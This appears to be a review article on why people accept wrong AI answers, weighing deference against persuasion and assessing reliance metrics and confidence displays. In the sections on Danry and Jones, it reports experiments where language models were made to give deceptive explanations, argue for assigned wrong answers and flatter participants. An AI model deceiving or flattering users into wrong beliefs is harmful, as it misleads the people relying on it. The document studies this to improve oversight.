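# Do remedies for accepting wrong AI answers depend on whether users defer or are persuaded?

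## Two explanations for why people accept wrong AI answers

Overreliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Underreliance means rejecting an answer that is right. Both are behaviours, whereas trust is an attitude towards the system. Someone can distrust a chatbot and still copy its answer when short of time. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT, make overreliance easy because they produce invented facts as fluently and confidently as true ones. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lawyers who filed a court brief with six case citations that an LLM had made up.

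Researchers give two broad explanations for why people accept wrong AI answers. In cue deference, the person accepts an answer because of its source or appearance, without weighing the reasons for it. In persuasion, the person changes their mind because of the reasons or evidence in the answer.

Each explanation tends to come with its own remedies, so choosing an explanation partly determines the remedy. In *International AI Safety Report*, a review by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss the tendency to follow automated advice in a section on human autonomy, and AI's persuasive power in a section on manipulation. In the autonomy section, they propose that users learn what to expect of a system's performance and think slowly before acting. For manipulation, they propose training AI to be truthful, monitoring its outputs, labelling AI-generated text and educating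 the public.

### Where the two ideas come from

The idea of deference comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, and above all from aviation and healthcare. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley separated misuse of automation (relying on it too much) from disuse (relying on it too little). Automation bias, the best-known form of cue deference, is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking for oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes Mosier and colleagues' definition of it as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Automation bias produces errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports both in an experiment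 where 120 medical students near the end of their degrees prescribed drugs in a simulated system whose alerts were sometimes wrong. Even without a chatbot's eloquence, wrong support raised omission errors by 25 to 33%, and the students followed false alerts at rates between 52 and 66%, depending on the difficulty of the task and on interruptions.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, proposed that a message can change people's minds by two routes. On the central route, people think through the arguments. On the peripheral route, they respond to cues around the message, such as who delivers it. The classic evidence is an advertising experiment that Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann reported in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*. Undergraduates read a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments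 for a product, endorsed by either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. The quality of the arguments made more difference among students whom the experimenters had given a reason to care about the product, while the endorser made more difference among the rest.

Psychologists call both routes persuasion. Some definitions, including the one in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), also require an intention to influence. For choosing a remedy, it is more useful to count only the central route as persuasion and to drop the requirement of intention. Under this definition, a chatbot with no aim can still persuade by giving a bad reason, and a user who falls for its tone has deferred to a cue.

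### A price that goes up and comes down

Suppose a shop raises the price of a coat by 20% and later cuts it by 20%, and a customer asks an AI assistant how the final price compares with the original. The assistant wrongly replies that the price is unchanged "because the changes cancel". The final price is 4% lower, because the 20% cut applies to the raised price. A coat that cost 100 goes up to 120, then down by 24 to 96.

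Two customers, Ruth and Tom, both accept the reply. Ruth has asked the assistant a dozen questions that day without any trouble. The reply looks neat and comes at once, so she copies "unchanged" into her notes. If the answer had been "4% lower", she would have copied that. Tom weighs the reason given in the reply and finds it convincing. He thinks a 20% rise and a 20% fall are equal and opposite, so they cancel out. He misses that the second 20% applies to a larger sum than the first.

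The two acceptances look the same on the screen, and the difference would show only if the reply changed. Ruth would hesitate if it were attributed to an anonymous forum instead of the assistant, but Tom would not. Tom would balk if the reason were gibberish, while Ruth would never notice. Because Tom did some thinking and it led him wrong, advice to "think harder" may help him less than it seems it should.

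Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* gives a current version of the deference explanation. It coined the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny, in a way that overrides both intuition and deliberation. Ruth has surrendered in this sense and Tom has not, although they gave the same answer. The overview *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises Shaw and Nave's three preregistered experiments, in which 1,372 participants could consult an AI assistant while they worked on an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test. The test consists of short puzzles like the one Ruth and Tom answered, whose obvious answers are wrong. The experimenters varied how accurate the assistant was.

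Any remedy must also work when a correct answer resembles the wrong one. A price that rises by 25% and then falls by 20% is unchanged, because 100 becomes 125 and 20% of 125 is 25. A customer who learns to reject every answer of "unchanged" will be right about the coat but wrong about this price.

### What each explanation predicts

If people defer, an answer's influence depends on its source and format. They should accept the same wrong answer less often from a source with a poor reputation, and about equally often whether its reasons are strong, weak or absent. Two kinds of remedy should then work. A reliability display shows users how likely the AI is to be right, for example with a score, highlighting or a disclaimer. It corrects the cue they rely on: if Ruth learns that the assistant gets four in ten percentage questions wrong, she has less reason to trust its neat reply. A cognitive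 forcing function is an interface step that makes users think before they can accept an answer, such as requiring them to enter their own answer first. It prevents the quick acceptance that deference depends on. A critique of the argument should do little for Ruth, because she never read the argument.

If people are persuaded by the AI's reasons, they should accept answers with good-looking reasons more often than answers with poor ones, and who the message comes from should matter less. Remedies should then address the reasons themselves. Users can criticise the argument, read a counterargument (here, that 20% of 120 is 24, not 20), or receive an inoculation, which is an advance warning with a weakened example of the misleading argument and its refutation. A score of 60% doesn't refute the reason that persuaded Tom, so he can still assume that this reply is one of the sound ones, and a forced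 pause gives him time to go over the same bad reason again.

These are predictions about what should matter more, not absolute rules. In the advertising experiment, both arguments and endorsers had some influence, and involvement changed how much each mattered. Tom may weigh reasons when he is about to buy the coat and defer when he only wants to settle a bet.

The two explanations can also mix, and this may be common. The mere presence, length or fluency of an explanation can act as a cue. The person takes it as a sign that someone or something has worked the answer out, and accepts the answer without following the explanation. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, report an earlier result of Petty and Cacioppo: people who seemed to be processing a message by rules of thumb agreed with it more when it had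 nine arguments than when it had three. Fluency could work in the same way. Ibrahim and colleagues describe users who mistake stylistic polish for reliability, and *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* adds that a coherent recommendation reduces the effort readers put into finding another interpretation.

The experiment by Marusich and colleagues partly fits this pattern. They showed 320 people AI predictions, such as whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only the prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but the more persuasive styles did not increase this further. In an exploratory analysis, reliance on wrong predictions rose as much as reliance on right ones, and in some cases more. We would expect these results if people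 relied more on the AI simply because it gave an explanation. But the neutral explanations also contained reasons, which may have convinced some readers, and the exaggerated language in the extreme ones may have put others off. The result favours the mixed case but is not conclusive.

The two explanations cannot be matched to separate remedies when users treat an AI's reasons as a cue to accept its answer. The text of the argument influences these users, as in persuasion, but, as in deference, they have not weighed it. A counterargument might help them simply because they would then see an explanation on each side. It might also help to show them that wrong answers come with explanations that look as good as those for right answers.

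### How researchers measure reliance

Comparing remedies requires a measure that counts both kinds of mistake, but researchers have not agreed on one. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found about a dozen metrics. The most common, used in 16 of the studies, was the accuracy of the final decision, which cannot distinguish a user who judged the advice well from one who already agreed with it.

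Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used a design that deals with this problem, for an experiment in which most remedies lowered reliance on good and bad advice alike. Participants answered a question on their own, then saw the LLM's advice, then answered again. The analysis kept only the cases in which the first answer differed from the advice, because a person who already agrees with the AI reveals nothing by agreeing afterwards. In the remaining cases the person either switches to the advice or keeps their own answer. This gives three numbers:

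- Relative LLM reliance (RLR) is the share of cases with right advice in which the person switched to it.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the person did not switch.
- The appropriate reliance ratio (ARR) is RLR / (1 − RSR), the rate of accepting right advice divided by the rate of accepting wrong advice.

An ARR of 1 means that people follow right and wrong advice equally often, so they cannot tell the difference or do not try. An ARR above 1 means they show discernment by following right advice more often than wrong advice, while one below 1 means they do worse than chance.

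Some invented numbers show how the measure behaves.

| Group | Accepts right advice (RLR) | Accepts wrong advice (1 − RSR) | RSR | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 70% | 60% | 0.40 | 1.17 |
| Remedy A | 50% | 43% | 0.57 | 1.16 |
| Remedy B | 70% | 45% | 0.55 | 1.56 |

Remedy A has cut overreliance by 17 percentage points, slightly more than remedy B, so it would look like the more successful remedy in a study that reported only overreliance. But users of A also accept far less correct advice, and their ARR has not changed. This is blanket scepticism, in which people accept fewer answers of every kind but are no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Remedy B has improved discernment. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) formally distinguishes between the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely and the loss caused by failing to tell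 situations apart.

Blanket scepticism does more harm when the AI is more accurate. Bo and colleagues gave right and wrong advice equally often, which is a good way to test whether users can tell them apart. But suppose a user and an AI disagree 100 times and the AI is right 90 times. On average, Remedy A would stop the user from accepting 1.7 wrong answers, but also 18 right ones. Remedy B would stop them from accepting 1.5 wrong answers without making them reject any right ones.

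ARR has a weakness of its own, since a ratio flatters people who accept almost nothing. Someone who follows 10% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice scores 2.0, better than remedy B, while throwing away nine good answers in ten. For this reason ARR needs RLR and RSR beside it. Definitions also vary in a way that affects comparisons. For Bo and colleagues, a person who moves from one wrong answer to another wrong answer on the AI's advice has over-relied. The version that Raees and Papangelis trace to Schemmer and colleagues leaves such cases out and counts only people whose first answer was right. (In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) and other work on AI advice in general, RLR goes by the name of relative AI reliance, or RAIR.)

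A harder problem is that the two-stage design misses part of what it is meant to study. Many people would say the coat's price was unchanged before seeing any AI's reply. If the AI then agrees with them, the study doesn't count their case, although the reply may have ended any doubts they had. People who must answer first have also already done some thinking, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that this step may itself be a form of cognitive forcing. They defend it because people who see the question and advice together have less reason to engage, which can artificially raise overreliance. They may be right, but many people, including Ruth, use chatbots in just that way. Two-stage studies may therefore understate deference in ordinary use.

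### Why a successful remedy does not reveal the cause

Suppose a disclaimer under the assistant's reply lowers acceptance of the wrong answer, "unchanged", from 60% to 45% and leaves acceptance of right answers at 70%. The deference explanation predicted that disclaimers would work, but this result doesn't show that the users had been deferring, because the disclaimer could also have worked on Tom, who was not deferring.

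A line such as "remember to verify this" may lower Ruth's opinion of the assistant, as intended. It may also lead Tom to return to the argument, work out 20% of 120, and see that his reason fails. *Check the box!*, a paper on AI advice in the selection of job candidates, describes this path, in which people who know that a system makes errors are expected to think more carefully about its recommendations and check them more. So a remedy meant to change how users see the source can also work by making them examine the content. It can also work without doing either. Bo and colleagues suggest that a static disclaimer may add just enough friction to interrupt a habit. If so, the reliability display works as a forcing function, and the information it gives about reliability hardly matters.

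A counterargument can also correct a user who deferred to the AI and was never persuaded. Ruth accepted the wrong answer without considering the argument for it, but she may well drop it if she sees the counterargument that 20% of 120 is 24. The counterargument might save her from having to check the answer herself, or seeing it might make her realize that the answer is disputed. A remedy's failure doesn't refute an explanation either. If users can't interpret a highlighting scheme, it won't reduce deference, even when deference is the only reason they accept wrong answers.

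Averages also make the mechanism harder to identify. Suppose 60 people in a hundred accept the wrong price, 30 of them like Ruth and 30 like Tom. If a remedy stops 15 of them from accepting it, it may have worked on half of one group or on some of both. The ARR is the same in each case.

To identify the cause, an experimenter has to vary the suspected cause and hold the answer fixed, as the advertising study did with endorsers and arguments. The simplest experiment on AI answers shows some people the wrong answer alone and others the same answer with its reasons. If the second group accepts the answer no more often, the reasons added nothing. If it accepts the answer more often, the cause could be persuasion or the mixed case, and the experimenter must then vary how good the reasons are to distinguish them.

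## Whether the AI's reasons add influence beyond its answer

Several researchers have shown some people an AI's answer alone and others the same answer with its reasons. If the two groups respond alike, the result is hard to interpret, because readers can supply reasons of their own. If Tom reads only the answer "unchanged", he may come up with the mistaken reason that a 20% rise and a 20% fall cancel out, and find the answer just as convincing as if the assistant had given that reason. The two groups would then accept the answer equally often, even though Tom accepted it for a reason. The test measures only what the stated reasons add to the ones readers can supply, so it is most informative on questions where readers could not easily have thought of the reasons themselves.

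### Advice on a moral dilemma

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether ChatGPT's reasons add influence beyond its recommendation. Their analysis covers 1,269 people, who were asked in May 2023 whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge so that his body stops a runaway trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Before answering, participants read a reply that ChatGPT had given to a question of this kind in December 2022, soon after its release. The reply either recommended sacrificing one person to save five or recommended against it. For some participants, the experimenters deleted the argument and left the wording of the recommendation unchanged. They also credited the reply either to ChatGPT or to a moral advisor. The table gives the share of people in each group who judged it right to push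 the stranger.

| Source and form of the advice | Advice to push | Advice not to push | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% | 59 |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% | 54 |

Every group received advice, so influence here is the gap between the responses of people given one recommendation and those given the other. Adding an argument did not widen this gap. With ChatGPT's advice, the gap was smaller when an argument was included, although that difference could easily be due to chance. The source of the advice made no reliable difference either.

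Participants noticed both the arguments and the source of the advice. On a scale from 0 to 6, they rated the plausibility of ChatGPT's advice at 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without one. They also gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the moral advisor (2.28 against 2.91). Neither perception changed what they judged right. Krügel and colleagues conclude that a dilemma is uncomfortable, that people take any advice as an easy way out, and that they justify this to themselves afterwards. In support, they point out that people who followed ChatGPT's advice rated it more plausible than people who followed the identical advice from the moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79 for advice with an argument).

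This result doesn't fit either explanation neatly. If people were persuaded, the argument should have mattered, and if they deferred, the source should have mattered, but neither did. The result is closer to deference, because people followed the recommendation and its reasons made no difference. But in the bridge dilemma, readers can easily think of reasons themselves. Most adults can see that five lives outweigh one and that it is wrong to use a person to stop the trolley, so the recommendation may only have determined which of these reasons they focused on.

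The experiment can show influence but not overreliance or discernment, because a dilemma has no correct answer. The replies were a few sentences long and came from an early version of ChatGPT. By the time of the study, newer versions no longer took sides on the trolley problem. With about 160 people in each of the eight groups, the experiment could also have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

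### Wrong verdicts on headlines and trivia

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) asked 1,192 participants to each rate 20 statements that were either true or false, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating each statement, participants saw an AI verdict on it and could revise their rating. Some participants rated news headlines and others rated trivia. Within each group, some saw only the verdict ("This is FALSE") and others also saw an explanation. GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, had written one honest and one deceptive explanation for every statement, and about half of the verdicts were wrong.

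Explanations added to the influence of wrong verdicts on headlines, but the verdict alone accounted for about 70% of the total shift in belief for both true and false headlines. According to the regression estimates, a wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in a false headline by 0.71 points and lowered belief in a true one by 1.72 points. An explanation added 0.32 points to the first shift and 0.72 to the second.

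On trivia, the AI's verdict alone accounted for almost all of the change in belief. It raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points and lowered belief in true ones by 2.57, while explanations added 0.01 and 0.28, neither of which was statistically significant. Danry and colleagues suggest that people care little about trivia, so they change their minds without needing reasons. The scale may also have limited the effect of explanations, since its ends are only four points apart and a fall of 2.57 uses up much of that distance. That can't fully explain the result, because belief in the false statements still had room to rise and explanations didn't raise it.

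The results on trust point the same way. People who reported more trust in the AI followed its bare verdicts on headlines more, as deference predicts, but trust made no reliable difference to the extra influence of its explanations. Plausibly, people followed the verdicts because they trusted the source, while the explanations influenced them in some other way. But participants rated their trust after the task, which weakens this evidence, because having just followed the AI twenty times may have led them to report more trust.

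### Invalid, empty and exaggerated reasons

If the extra influence came from reasons, it should depend on how good the reasons were. Danry and colleagues tested this by sorting the explanations by logical validity, meaning whether the verdict follows if the explanation is true. One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supporting it described a bus tour with a different name, which doesn't show that the event existed. Invalid explanations like this one lowered belief in false headlines by an estimated 0.35 points compared with valid ones. (One sentence in the paper describes this as an increase, but the sign of the estimate and the heading above it indicate a decrease.) The researchers found no reliable effect of validity on true headlines or on trivia.

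Someone who took the mere presence of an explanation as a cue would not have noticed whether it was valid, so some readers were apparently weighing the content. Visible errors in some of the invalid explanations may have helped readers reject the answer. However, each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations belonged to different headlines, and part of the difference may come from how believable the headlines were.

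In a follow-up analysis, longer deceptive explanations did not have more influence than shorter ones. We would expect them to if people treated length as a sign of careful work. Length made no difference to belief in false headlines, and people believed true headlines more when the explanation of why they were supposedly false was longer. Perhaps a longer text gives the reader more chances to notice that something is wrong.

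Danry and colleagues expected that even poor reasons would influence people, because they had concluded from earlier research on placebic explanations that the presence of an explanation can change beliefs whatever its quality. A placebic explanation has the form of a reason but no content, as if the assistant had replied that the price is unchanged "because the final price equals the original one". Langer, Blank and Chanowitz studied placebic information in everyday dealings between people in 1978, Folkes partly replicated their work in 1985, and Eiband and colleagues applied the idea to trust in intelligent systems in 2019.

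Their own results only partly support that, since explanations added nothing on trivia and invalid ones had less influence on false headlines. But an invalid explanation can still have content. The bus tour was at least an alleged fact, and it may have looked like evidence. To separate the effect of a reason's form from that of its content, an experiment would need to present the same wrong answer with no reason, with an empty reason and with a real-looking reason. Neither Krügel and colleagues nor Danry and colleagues included an empty reason.

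In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, more persuasive styles raised reliance no more than neutral ones. Extremely persuasive explanations made people much slower to decide, and accuracy was about the same in every condition. About 30% of participants who saw only the prediction were more accurate than the AI, compared with 24% of those who read the extremely persuasive explanations, but this difference was not statistically significant. The prompts changed only the style and gave the model no new facts, and participants could see the student's or worker's details themselves. The findings are therefore consistent with Danry and colleagues' result on validity, in that content that seems to support the answer can add influence where emphatic language does not.

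### Conversations against bare hints

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that include a comparison of whole conversations with bare hints. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question, similar to the coat puzzle, asked whether a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its ten-day size on day 5 or day 9. Participants then took advice on five of the questions and answered those again. The adviser was usually a language model told to argue as effectively as it could for an assigned answer, right or wrong. The first four questions gave it a track record. The fifth, on which it always argued against the participant's own answer, tested the effect of that record.

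In the third experiment, 420 students at an American university either discussed each question with GPT-4.5 for up to five minutes or read a single line that gave the assistant's answer without a reason. The assistant was right on all of the first four questions for half of the students and wrong on all four for the other half. Half of each group also received feedback, meaning they saw the correct answer after each question. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The assistant recommended the wrong answer to this question, so everyone who accepted its advice was overrelying on it. The table gives the share who did.

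| Form of advice | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of students gave up a correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. Conversations had the larger effect in all four rows and columns of the comparison, which is strong evidence that an AI's influence goes beyond its answer.

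The comparison between hints and conversations is weaker evidence that the reasons caused the difference. Conversations contain arguments, but also replies to objections, compliments and goodwill. The wording also differed. The instructions attributed the hints to "an experimental AI assistant", whereas the procedure for conversations, carried over from the first experiment, mentioned only "an advisor". The word "experimental" might make people cautious.

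To find what made the AI persuasive, Jones and colleagues used a language model to tag the strategies in all 3,563 conversations from the four experiments. When the AI flattered a participant who disagreed with it, the odds of winning that person over were about 1.5 times as high. Misleading statements had a similar association with success. Mathematics and appeals to general principles had no reliable association with success, and appeals to authority were associated with failure. Because the AI might have been flattering people who were already coming round, the researchers also analysed its first message alone, taking account of how the participant had opened. Flattery was still associated with success, but this is a correlation and doesn't show that flattery persuaded people. GPT-5, the model in the fourth experiment, flattered participants in 8% of comparable conversations, against 40%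 for GPT-4.5, yet participants still adopted GPT-5's position 83% of the time.

Better evidence that reasons mattered comes from comparing how often students accepted right and wrong advice. Among students who received no feedback, Jones and colleagues looked at cases in the first four questions where student and adviser disagreed. In conversations, students accepted 81% of right advice and 48% of wrong advice. With hints, the figures were 25% and 32%. The appropriate reliance ratio introduced earlier was therefore about 1.7 for conversations and 0.8 for hints. A one-line hint without reasons contains nothing that could help a reader tell a good answer from a bad one, but an argument can have flaws that a reader can notice, and some students seem to have noticed them.

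The conversations improved discernment, but they also raised acceptance of wrong advice by 16 percentage points compared with hints. The analysis was exploratory, and the gap between right and wrong advice did not appear consistently on students' first question. Part of the gap probably arose because GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned a false position mid-conversation, most often in the sourdough case, where it gave up the wrong answer in 54% of its attempts.

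### What a track record changes

Jones and colleagues found that people follow a source less when it has often been wrong, as deference predicts, but only if they are told it was wrong. In the first experiment, 123 students received feedback after each question, and the fifth question was one they felt unsure about. On that question, 95% switched to the AI's answer if its previous four answers had all been right, 80% if two had been right, and 61% if all four had been wrong. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure the students were. In the second experiment, another 128 students followed the same procedure without feedback, and the figures were 90%, 88% and 89%, so the track record had no effect.

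The third experiment confirmed this with random assignment and a harder question. An assistant that had been wrong every time still led 48% of the students to abandon a correct answer they had been almost certain of. The figure for an assistant that had always been right was lower, at 38%, but the difference could easily be chance.

Whether feedback worked differently for hints and conversations depends on the measure. With feedback, a bad record instead of a good one cut acceptance by 46 percentage points in conversations and by 19 points with hints, but acceptance of hints started at 25% and had less far to fall. The planned analysis compared odds, the number of people who accept for each one who refuses. The odds fell from about 2:1 to about 1:4 in conversations, roughly an eightfold drop, and from 1:3 to about 1:16 with hints, roughly a fivefold drop. The difference between these drops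 was not statistically significant. On a secondary measure, the change in students' confidence, the effect of the record was about twice as large in conversations, a difference that only just reached significance.

Jones and colleagues favor the simpler interpretation, in which feedback on both hints and conversations taught students whether the assistant's answer was a good guide. Conversation then added influence of its own. On this account, both explanations hold. A student can trust the assistant less because of its record and still find its argument convincing, which would explain why 21% followed a discredited assistant in conversation and only 6% followed a discredited hint. With groups of about fifty, neither figure was reliably above chance.

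People can also know that an adviser is unreliable without acting on it. In the first experiment, students rated the consistently wrong assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability but still adopted its answer 61% of the time on the last question. In the second, without feedback, they reported that it had said incorrect things more often than the assistant that was always right, but followed it just as much. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep an answer of their own but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

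Acceptance was high from the first question, although the researchers had expected people to start out wary and relax as the assistant proved reliable. The main effect of feedback was to lower acceptance when the assistant was wrong. Such feedback is rare outside the laboratory, because people usually ask about things they don't already know, and the results of financial or career advice arrive late and have many causes.

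### Names on the advice

The moral advisor and ChatGPT had equal influence on the bridge dilemma, but the named source can matter more when people judge an argument. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people to rate the logical accuracy of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy. One, for example, appealed to tradition by arguing that people should keep fearing snakes because that fear has long saved lives in Nepal. Everyone read the same comments, but participants in four groups each saw one label throughout, which attributed the comments to a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance. A fifth group saw no label.

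On a five-point scale, fallacious comments scored 2.40 without a label, 2.53 with the AI label, 3.35 with the human label and 3.37 with the label "human with AI assistance". Sound comments scored about 3.8 in all four conditions. The two labels that mentioned a human therefore raised scores only for fallacious comments, so people distinguished less well between sound and fallacious ones. People who saw either of these labels also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests that they examined the comments less closely.

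This is cue deference, but to people rather than to AI. The AI label barely raised ratings compared with no label, so the study does not support the idea that a machine's authority makes its bad arguments more convincing. However, the study concerns comments by strangers, not answers to the reader's own questions. Someone may distrust an AI in a debate and still trust it with percentages. Labels on AI partners in political chats raise the separate issue of warnings.

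In the fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues, online participants took advice from either GPT-5 or another participant, both labelled "an advisor". They adopted GPT-5's position 83% of the time and the human's 65% of the time. Nearly everyone who talked to GPT-5 realised that it was an AI, so its advantage could have come from its reputation as well as from its messages, which were about four times as long as the human advisers'.

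The effect of track record suggests that the messages add influence beyond the answer. All participants in this experiment received feedback. GPT-5 won over more than 90% of them on the final question after four right answers, against 55% after two right and two wrong. Human advisers won over 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. A good record should have been as useful a cue for judging a human adviser as for judging GPT-5. But the human advisers often had to defend answers they did not understand, and when they argued for a true answer they made false statements in 35% of conversations, against 5% for GPT-5. Their arguments apparently undermined the trust their record had earned. Jones and colleagues also suggest that people may expect a machine to behave more consistently than a person and so read more into its past.

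### Where each explanation fits best

The answer alone accounted for most of the AI's influence on the bridge dilemma and on trivia, probably for different reasons. Readers already knew the arguments about the dilemma, while on trivia they had little knowledge and little at stake, so a verdict was enough. Stated reasons added most on headlines and reasoning puzzles, where the reply could contain something new to readers that they could at least partly assess. Readers did not necessarily assess it well, so the wrong answer "unchanged" is more dangerous with a plausible reason than without one for someone who would otherwise have worked out the price.

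Back-and-forth exchanges favour persuasion, but they need not be long. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes and contained about six messages. Longer conversations were no more successful, and in the second experiment they were slightly less so. Conversation may help because the assistant can answer a user's particular doubt, which a static explanation cannot do. That would fit the modest effect of one-off explanations in Danry and colleagues' study. The comparison is only suggestive, though, because the two studies also differ in their questions and models, and GPT-3 was a much weaker writer than GPT-4.5.

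Prior confidence has the clearest effect. Jones and colleagues pooled the questions on which an AI's truthfulness was independent of its record, and found that people who were 50% confident were about equally easy to move towards a right or a wrong answer. At 90% confidence, the AI had an advantage of around 17 percentage points when it argued for the truth. Most of that advantage arose because people who were confidently right were harder to talk out of their answer than unsure people, while people who were confidently wrong were almost as easy to correct. Knowledge therefore gives a reader something to test the reasons against, while an unsure reader accepts good and bad arguments alike, much as a deferring reader would. But being confident doesn't mean a reader knows the answer, since 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

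In the first three experiments, people who scored higher on need for cognition, a measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, were more resistant to the AI's arguments. The AI's success rate was about four percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in that score. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability gave no such protection. In Danry and colleagues' study, a higher score on the Cognitive Reflection Test did not reliably protect people from wrong verdicts either, with or without explanations. Readiness to examine an argument may help even where skill at puzzles does not, but one modest correlation is weak evidence for this.

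Jones and colleagues compared bare hints with conversations only on questions about which the students felt confident. Bare hints had little effect there, especially from a source with a bad record. The most useful comparison would cover questions on which students felt unsure, because that is mostly when people consult a chatbot. Conversations won over up to 95% of students on such questions, but the experiments did not test bare hints on them. If hints had done nearly as well, the 95% would mostly reflect deference, and the arguments would have added little. If hints had done much worse, even unsure users would need reasons before they accept an answer.

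## Showing users how reliable the AI is

Chatbot users rarely get the feedback that made the students in Jones and colleagues' study wary of a bad adviser, so designers have tried displaying the AI's reliability next to its answer instead.

A display can reduce overreliance only if the model or its designer produces a signal of likely accuracy, the interface shows it, and the user notices it, understands it and adjusts how much weight to give the answer. If the assistant in the price example attached "40% confident" to its reply, Ruth should see the figure, realise that such replies are wrong more often than right, and hesitate before copying "unchanged" into her notes. Any of these steps can fail. The signal may be inaccurate, Ruth may misread it, or she may have seen so many that she no longer looks.

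Designers have tried four main kinds of display.

| Display | In the price example | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Static disclaimer | "Remember to verify this" under every reply | None, since the text never changes |
| Numerical confidence | "40% confident" | Usually the model's own estimate |
| Verbal uncertainty | "I'm not sure, but the price is unchanged" | The model's own estimate or a designer's wording |
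| Highlighting | The word "unchanged" on a red background | Usually the probability with which the model wrote each word |

### Where the signal comes from

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next and usually picks one of the most likely. Developers can often see the natural logarithm of the chosen token's probability, called its log-probability. A token with a probability of 100% has a log-probability of 0, one with 50% has about −0.69, and one with 37% has about −1.

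Highlighting shows these numbers as colours. Bo and colleagues used a strong red for tokens with a log-probability below −1 and a lighter pink for those between −1 and −0.5 (−0.5 is a probability of 61%). In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) scored whole words by averaging the log-probabilities of a word's tokens, turning the average back into a probability and subtracting it from 1. For example, if a model writes "uncertainty" as "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 90%, the average log-probability is about −0.30. That is a probability of 74%, so the word gets an uncertainty of 26%.

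A token's probability measures how likely the model was to write that token after the text so far, which can be higher or lower than the probability that the claim is true. Take the price that rises by 25% and falls by 20%, for which "unchanged" is right. The model might give "unchanged" 40%, "identical" 30% and "equal" 25%. These make the same claim and total 95%, but the word the model writes gets a highlight because the probability is split among them. With the coat, the model may first write that the changes cancel. "Unchanged" then has a probability near 100% and gets no highlight, although it is wrong. The mistake is in "cancel", and that word can also have a high probability if the misconception is common in the model's training text.

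Numerical scores usually come from asking the model how sure it is. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers scored at 70% are right. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier findings that models asked for their certainty often give poorly calibrated estimates, worse than those researchers can infer from the models' implicit signals. Whether a model gives an estimate at all can also depend on how the question is asked. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), researchers asked six models how confident they were in 1,260 pieces of their own work on child-welfare prediction. In 331 cases, the model chose "N/A" when asked for a percentage but picked a confidence category when offered categories.

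Even perfectly calibrated confidence scores may not help users tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model attaches 70% to each of 100 answers, and 70 of them are right. A user who accepts them all accepts 30 wrong answers, and one who rejects them all loses 70 right ones. Because every answer has the same score, the user can't use it to identify the 30 wrong ones. To improve discernment, scores must differ between right and wrong answers, which calibration doesn't guarantee. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an earlier study in which confidence scores calibrated people's trust but did not make their decisions more accurate, because people could not tell right from wrong answers within the same confidence band.

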